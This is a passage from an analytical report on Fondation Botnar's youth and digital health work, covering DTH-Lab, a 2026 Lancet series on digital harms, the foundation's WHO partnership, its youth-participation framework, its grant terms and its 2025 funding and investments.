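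### DTH-Lab

The Digital Transformations for Health Lab (DTH-Lab) is more of a research organisation. It began in August 2023 with a 3.5-year grant from the foundation, according to Fondation Botnar's *DTH-Lab*, and works to put the Commission's recommendations into practice. The University of Geneva hosts it, and it has regional hubs in Africa, Asia and Europe. Its director is Kickbusch, who co-chaired the Commission. The lab continues an inquiry that the foundation had already helped to fund, with some of the same people.

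DTH-Lab's *Building an ecosystem for public value* introduces Regional Youth Champions, who speak for the programme in their regions, and a youth network for people under 30. Students and early-career professionals from low- and middle-income countries can also join a yearly fellowship to work on a specific area of the lab's research. Young people are also represented on the steering committee.

DTH-Lab does not explain how it selects the Champions or the committee's young members. It calls young people "key partners" and says they should help design and govern health systems. Their role within DTH-Lab is more limited, because the steering committee gives "strategic and governance advice" and so does not appear to control the budget or the research agenda. In the foundation's terms, this looks like consultative participation with some collaboration on individual projects.

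Young people had a larger role in a declaration on healthy societies that the WHO launched in 2024. According to Fondation Botnar, DTH-Lab led the drafting as a member of the WHO Youth Council and worked with young leaders for eight months. The declaration asks governments for health education, accessible care and youth leadership.

DTH-Lab has also worked on the Commission's idea of data solidarity. At its public launch in October 2023 it presented PLUTO, an online tool for judging whether a use of data has public value, and it later published a glossary of data solidarity with the University of Vienna. In 2026 it turned to national strategies. *Digitally enabled health systems that address the needs of young people* (Mitra and Silberzahn, 2026) sets out a framework for the health officials who write and carry out these strategies. The framework addresses the neglect of young people that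 the Commission had found in African strategies.

### Unsafe design and AI

The rest of DTH-Lab's recent work concerns the "digital determinants of health", the ways digital technology affects health outside the clinic. It collaborated on the WHO Regional Office for Europe's policy brief *Addressing the digital determinants of youth mental health and well-being* (2025), which reports that studies have linked technology use to both better and worse mental health.

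On 5 October 2026 *The Lancet* published a three-paper series on the subject. DTH-Lab co-hosted the launch, titled *Unsafe by design?*. According to the series, the harm comes partly from how companies build their products. Companies use recommendation systems, notifications and personalised feeds to keep people online for longer because they earn money from attention, so telling families to limit screen time does not remove the cause.

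The evidence comes from an umbrella review of 121 existing reviews, covering 2,790 studies and more than nine million people aged up to 24, according to ICT&health's *Youth digital health needs more than screen-time limits*. The reviews linked digital media use to harms, including worse mental health, poorer sleep and less physical activity, more often than to benefits. Problematic use, which interferes with other parts of life, may be a better guide to risk than hours on a screen.

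Most of the studies in this large review are observational, so they cannot establish whether digital media causes distress; distressed teenagers may also go online more. In *Beyond screen time* (Almeida, 2026), Alex Beattie of Victoria University of Wellington points out that much of the research also relies on self-reports and measures digital media use inconsistently. Beattie reads the population-wide estimates of harm as showing the possible scale of the problem, without proving that digital media caused it.

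The series argues that governments should act anyway, as the Commission did in 2021. It calls on them to make children's online safety an immediate global priority (Hindustan Times, *Scale of digital media use and its harmful effects justify action now*, 2026) and to make technology companies share data on how their products' features affect health (ABC Color, *Lancet*, 2026). The demand for data is easier to defend than most because the data would help answer the question that observational studies cannot. Companies routinely test product changes on users, but outside researchers rarely see the results.

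The proposals on international law go further. According to the Korean news report *시민 전에 소비자부터 되는 디지털 시대⋯기업 설계, 정부 방치* (정, 2026), the series calls for a global treaty under the WHO and a new international body to monitor the harm AI does to young people. The WHO's *The digital choices shaping our children’s health* also places generative AI among the "powerful determinants" of health. But the umbrella review covered digital media in general, so the case for a separate AI body rests more on precaution than on the review's findings. Ahn Do-hyun of Jeju National University told the Korean reporter that the direction was sound but the ideas were still only proposals, and that independent researchers would need to test whether each measure reduces harm and what side effects it has.

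The series supports part of Amnesty's case for redesigning platforms. Outside experts also shared Amnesty's doubts about age limits. Beattie was sceptical of a ban for under-16s in New Zealand, and Hwang Soon-chan of Inha University preferred to examine how harmful content reaches users of every age.

### The WHO partnership and a global framework

Fondation Botnar (2025) announced a partnership with the WHO on 21 May 2025. The foundation committed CHF 8 million for 2025 to 2027, and the WHO is contributing CHF 4.6 million in kind. The foundation had given the WHO CHF 13 million since 2018, so its annual funding rises from roughly CHF 2 million to CHF 2.7 million. The new money will pay for guidance and for helping governments turn global priorities into national policy.

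Digital health is one of the partnership's three themes, alongside mental health and healthy cities. The announcement does not mention health data governance or the binding framework that Jasper had called for. The WHO is still the obvious place to negotiate such a framework, and Transform Health is trying to persuade its member states to do so.

Progress has been faster in Africa than globally. In June 2025 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) agreed to lead work on a continental framework for health data. Transform Health and its partners presented a first draft that December, and African Union states are due to adopt the framework in 2027. Common rules could make it easier to share records across borders for care and research, and give patients similar protection in each country.

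At the end of 2025, Transform Health was still building political support for a global framework. It wants the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, to endorse the framework through a resolution. A resolution would be weaker than what Jasper proposed in 2022, because it would not bind states as a treaty does. It would also come well after the Commission's 2023 deadline.

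### A broader agenda and uncertain funding

In 2025 Fondation Botnar shifted its emphasis from digital health towards young people's rights more broadly. Its *2025 at a glance* lists the WHO partnership, a new framework for youth participation, work with five cities and a UN declaration on mental health among the year's milestones. None of these is specifically about health data, though digital health remains part of the WHO partnership.

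DTH-Lab's 3.5-year grant from Fondation Botnar will run out in early 2027 if it began at the lab's launch in August 2023. The lab's founding brief names the foundation as its funder and invites others to contribute, and the foundation's page on the lab does not mention a second grant. The lab has promised to keep what it produces free to use after the project ends, which would keep its publications available but would not sustain the fellowships or the Champions.

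YET4H's future now depends on Transform Health. The coalition thanks its donors without naming them. It says cuts in development aid disrupted many of its partners in 2025, and it is still looking for money to carry out the laws and policies it has helped write. It has not announced a separate budget for the Youth Council.

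## A new strategy, a participation framework and changed funding terms, 2024 to 2026

The shift away from digital health followed a new strategy and a change of leadership. Germann stepped down as chief executive on 31 December 2023, as Fondation Botnar (2023) announced, and Alexander Schulze, the chief programme officer, stood in. Elsbeth Müller, a former head of UNICEF Switzerland and a board member since 2015, became chair in July 2024, according to Fondation Botnar (2024). In September Andrea Studer took over as chief executive. She had spent more than 20 years working on development for the Swiss foreign ministry, according to SwissFoundations' *Fondation Botnar appoints Andrea Studer as Chief Executive Officer*.

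Studer inherited the six-year strategy published in June 2024. Staff and board had revised it during 2023, after the foundation's first independent evaluation.

### The 2024 strategy

In Fondation Botnar's *Pathways to young people's wellbeing* (2024), the foundation concentrates on four themes (cities, digital transformation, mental health and public education) and eight countries: Colombia, Ecuador, Ghana, Indonesia, Romania, Senegal, Tanzania and Vietnam. It also continues to fund biomedical research. The digital theme has five lines of action:

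- promoting young people's digital rights and digital literacy
- supporting open digital tools for health and education, and investing in start-ups in the same fields
- paying for research on how digital technology and AI affect young people, especially in poorer countries and marginalised groups
- supporting laws and regulation that protect human rights
- helping young people develop and argue for their own ideas of a digital future

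The foundation wants to go "beyond self-regulation" to enforceable rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, content moderation and platform accountability. Germann had said much the same in his 2022 interview, but it is now the foundation's official policy. In the strategy, the foundation also counts private companies, alongside states, among the duty-bearers that can be held to account on the basis of human rights.

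The foundation hopes only to contribute to "increased collaborative efforts" towards better digital governance, which a grantee could achieve by holding meetings, without any law changing. Fondation Botnar's *Reporting guidance* (2025) gives grantees the same phrase as a category for reporting change. The foundation deliberately left it undefined and set no targets, reasoning that change looks different in different places. That is fair, since no funder can promise a new law, but it makes it hard to tell whether this part of the strategy is working.

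In the strategy, the foundation expects AI to improve young people's access to education and health care, but worries about privacy, biased data, targeted marketing and a lack of accountability. It argues that good governance is needed to get the benefits and prevent the harm. In 2020 it had still introduced itself to grantees as a foundation that "champions the use of AI". Some of that enthusiasm remained after the new strategy. In a November 2024 call for proposals, the foundation suggested using generative AI to strengthen young people's "sense of belonging and value" in schools and cities.

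#### The case for open tools

The foundation wants to support "digital public goods", which are free, open-source tools that anyone can adapt. Wikipedia is the best-known example. The foundation argues that such tools cost less to introduce, are easier to fit to local needs and do not depend on a technology company, so they can serve young people whom companies neglect because they cannot pay.

This argument is good on price and access but weaker on rights, because a free app can still collect too much data. Open code at least lets outsiders check what the app does. Someone also has to pay for servers and updates after the grant ends.

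Fondation Botnar's older policy, the *Global Access Approach* (2021), relied more on intellectual property. It required grantees to have a plan for protecting their results with patents or other rights. The results should ideally be free in low- and middle-income countries, or affordable if charging was necessary to sustain them. Companies could still profit from them in rich countries.

### Three forms of participation

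Studer (2025), in *International Youth Day 2025*, introduced a framework for youth participation that August. It is based on Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. It has three forms, and a school health chatbot can illustrate how they differ:

- **Consultative:** The developers ask pupils what they would want to ask the chatbot and whether they would trust it. The developers then make the decisions.
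- **Collaborative:** Pupils, nurses and developers decide together, for example, whether to store conversations and when the chatbot should alert an adult.
- **Youth-led:** Pupils set the agenda themselves. They may decide that the school needs a counsellor more than a chatbot.

In the first two cases, adults have usually already chosen to build a chatbot. Mercedes Alvarez Treveset, one of Amnesty's Digital Rights Champions, says in Studer's own article that young people must be equal partners from the start, "not after the agenda has already been set".

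Partners can choose the form that suits the situation, or combine forms. This flexibility is sensible, because pupils should not have to decide alone whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe, but it also lets a partner choose the least demanding form.

The reporting guidance does little to discourage that. Grantees' reports include a three-level scale for youth participation: lagging, expected and advanced. A project reaches the expected level if it offers "some opportunities" for young people to be consulted, collaborate or lead. The chatbot's developers could probably reach that level with a survey. The advanced level requires several well-designed processes, but the foundation's wording allows all of them to be consultations. The scale therefore measures the amount of participation better than the power young people have. The foundation says it wrote the scale without grantees and invites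 them to criticise it.

### What partners had already learned

The framework drew on the experience of the foundation's partners. In 2023, the foundation interviewed people from several programmes for its *Learnings from participatory programmes with young people* and found ten practices the programmes had in common. The programmes often hired staff for youth participation, paid for a planning phase, gave young people defined roles and trained adults to work with them. They still struggled to include a wide enough range of young people, and to grow without making participation worse.

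The four programmes that the foundation profiles differ in how much young people could decide:

| Programme | What young people did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tanga City Observatory, Tanzania | Collected data on waste and safety that government bodies use in decisions; more than 20 trainees founded their own organisation, which now has contracts | Few opportunities for young people with disabilities to lead |
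| Yoma, an African online platform for skills and jobs | Helped design the platform and now fill every post in its operations team | A clear definition of what young staff and the youth council can decide |
| S²Cities, in six cities in Asia and Latin America | Identified safety problems, then designed and tested solutions with officials | A larger part in strategic decisions |
| RIGHTS Click | Advised on strategy and led some projects | More members under 18, and a steering group that does more than advise |

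The foundation chose these programmes to show good practice, and the accounts reflect the views of the people running them, so they are more convincing about problems than about successes. Three of the four programmes had trouble giving young people real authority or defining it.

Two years later, Fondation Botnar's *Annual report 2025* came to a similar conclusion. Young people across its programmes reported more confidence, leadership skills and recognition, but participation "does not automatically translate into influence". The foundation found that participation works best when it has enough money and a place in formal decision-making.

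A road safety project in Vietnam supports this. Young people used an app to report dangerous roads, and Pleiku then became the first city in the country to introduce 30 km/h zones around schools, according to Fondation Botnar. In the framework's terms, this was mostly consultative, since young people supplied information and the authorities decided. It still led to a clearer policy change than any credited to RIGHTS Click, because it reached a city government that was able and willing to set speed limits.

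### Young people's say inside the foundation

In its strategy, the foundation promises young people opportunities to take part in decisions "both in our foundation and externally". There is much less evidence of such opportunities inside the foundation than outside it.

The foundation held "targeted consultations" with young people on what each theme should do. It does not say how many people it consulted, how it chose them or what it changed as a result. In June 2025 the board visited Ghana and met young people, policymakers and civil society groups. The foundation says the visit informed the board's discussions about carrying out the strategy. In the web version of the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, Müller and Studer connect the visit with "sharing power", but they do not mention any decision that young people shared in. By the foundation's definitions, both exercises were consultative.

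The board holds formal power. It has an investment commission and three committees, which cover audit and risk, human resources and organisation, and philanthropy. The philanthropy committee reviews grant applications and makes recommendations, and the board decides. Fondation Botnar does not list a youth body in this structure.

There is no sign of an earlier one either. In a Youth Day post in 2020, Fondation Botnar wrote about "sharing decision making power at the highest levels" and gave the example of a "global youth council" it had set up with coalition partners. That council, YET4H, advised Transform Health, not the foundation. Young people may advise the foundation informally, but it has not published any standing arrangement.

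Young people have no visible role in choosing grants. Fondation Botnar's *Standard application process* describes an earlier system in which staff, an expert commission and external reviewers assessed applications before the board decided. For the 2024 call, an internal panel reviewed short proposals, and internal and external experts then assessed the full ones (Fondation Botnar, 2024). Some of the experts may have been young, but the foundation does not say so.

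In the same call, the foundation promised "special consideration" to youth-led organisations and to those that involve young people in their governance. Judging by its published structure, the foundation does not involve young people in its own governance.

Board seats for young people call for caution, because the board is legally responsible for the endowment and has to follow the founder's wishes. A youth panel could still decide on some of the grants, or at least see proposals before the board does.

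### Who can apply, and on what terms

Fondation Botnar used to invite applications through open calls. Its *Fit for the future* (2020) offered CHF 10 million for projects using AI and other new technology. The second round, *Fit4Future Phase II* (2024), offered CHF 3.19 million for about five to seven projects in schools and cities. AI was now optional, and the foundation preferred proven tools to new ones.

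By August 2025, Fondation Botnar accepted applications by invitation only, apart from occasional open calls, according to its page *Funding opportunities*. The current page, *Funding*, does not mention open calls and says that the foundation does not accept unsolicited proposals.

| Date | Who could apply | Young people | Data and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Open call for projects in 11 countries | A strong voice in design and implementation | Secure consent and data management; compliance with local data protection law |
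| November 2024 | Open call in eight countries | Established relationships with young people | Preference for existing tools; guidance on good practice |
| August 2025 | By invitation, with occasional open calls | Innovations must be affordable, accessible and equitable for them | Digital projects should follow the Principles for Digital Development, a set of guidelines for aid projects, and serve the public good |
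| December 2026 | Partners that the foundation works with; no unsolicited proposals | No published condition | No published condition |

The new approach benefits the foundation's partners. The foundation used to fund only specific projects, usually for three years, but now offers long-term, flexible funding and helps partners build up their organisations. Youth-led groups often need this kind of support, and the young people who reviewed the draft Health Data Governance Principles had asked donors for it. But a new youth group unknown to the foundation can no longer apply.

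The current page also lists what the foundation will not fund, including religious promotion, party politics, standalone infrastructure, humanitarian aid, and organisations that discriminate or endanger people's health. The list no longer includes projects in war zones.

#### What the contracts may require

Grant contracts may contain conditions that the website does not list. Fondation Botnar does not publish its signed agreements, but it publishes a summary of its standard terms, *Funding Principles & Conditions* (2020), which the 2024 call still linked to. Grantees must report at least once a year, make the results free or affordable in poorer countries, accept liability for the project and follow the foundation's guidelines. The foundation can end the grant if they seriously breach the agreement. It negotiates these terms only in exceptional cases. The summarized terms do not require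 youth participation.

The rules on data are stricter. Under Fondation Botnar's *Databases & Data Protection Guidelines for grant recipients* (2020), grantees may normally use personal data only for the project and must destroy it when they no longer need it. The foundation may end the grant over any breach. But the guidelines have no special rules for children, so they do not explain who should consent for a 12-year-old or what happens when that child grows up.

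The guidelines also make every project database the "exclusive property" of the grantee and any partners that helped collect the data. While the foundation was calling on the world in 2020 to settle who owns health data, its own rules gave the databases to institutions rather than to the people the data described. Owning a database doesn't mean owning the facts about a person, and the guidelines refer to people's consent. Still, the guidelines were an obvious place for the foundation to try out its own argument about data ownership.

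Fondation Botnar's separate *Child Protection Guidelines* (2018) require grantees to prevent and report abuse and to let children raise concerns directly. The guidelines cite the Convention on the Rights of the Child but, apart from a rule against degrading images, do not cover online harm or the misuse of children's data.

In a self-assessment, Fondation Botnar (2022) acknowledged that it might need to evaluate more carefully how grantees handle data ownership and management. Under the published terms, the foundation can enforce data protection, while grantees merely report on youth participation. Without the signed agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the older data rules apply to new grants or whether any contract makes participation binding.

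### Where the money went in 2025

The foundation's accounts show CHF 39.3 million in funding for 2025, down from CHF 54.5 million in 2024. Nearly four-fifths of the 2025 funding, CHF 31.1 million, went to the Botnar Institute of Immune Engineering, a biomedical research institute.

The board also approved 18 grants worth CHF 8.6 million. Only one, worth CHF 348,964 or about 4% of the total, has "digital" in its title. It is for making digital services more accessible to people with disabilities in Morocco. The largest grant, of almost CHF 5 million, is for child rights work with Palestinian universities, and another is for work on youth participation in peace and security. The foundation was therefore still funding rights and participation, but little of the new money was for digital work.

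The list understates the foundation's work. It records the full value of a grant in the year the board approves it, so earlier multi-year grants do not appear again. The 18 grants do not include RIGHTS Click, which began its second phase in 2025, or DTH-Lab, whose work continued. They also do not include the WHO partnership.

Fondation Botnar had planned to choose the new Fit4Future projects by July 2025, but none of the 18 grants has the programme's name. The foundation tells readers to "watch this space" on its page about the call.

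The foundation now plans to work more closely with local partners in its eight focus countries. This could make it harder to renew RIGHTS Click after 2028, because none of the programme's three countries is a focus country.

#### Investments in companies

The foundation also invested CHF 4 million in 17 start-ups in 2025. Four provide health services, but the foundation describes only one of these, Huna, as using AI. It invested USD 150,000 in Huna, a Brazilian company that uses AI and blood tests to detect cancer early. The benefit to people aged 10 to 24 is not obvious, and the foundation does not explain it.

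A company like Huna raises many of the questions in the strategy, such as whether its data are biased and what else it may do with patients' results. The foundation says it has "specific criteria" for choosing companies but does not list them in the strategy. The terms it has published elsewhere are mostly financial. It invests in young companies that operate in low- and middle-income countries, always as a minority shareholder and never as the lead investor. It has not published any criteria on privacy, algorithmic bias or young people's rights. As a small shareholder, it would have little power to impose such conditions later, so it would need to agree on them with the company before investing.
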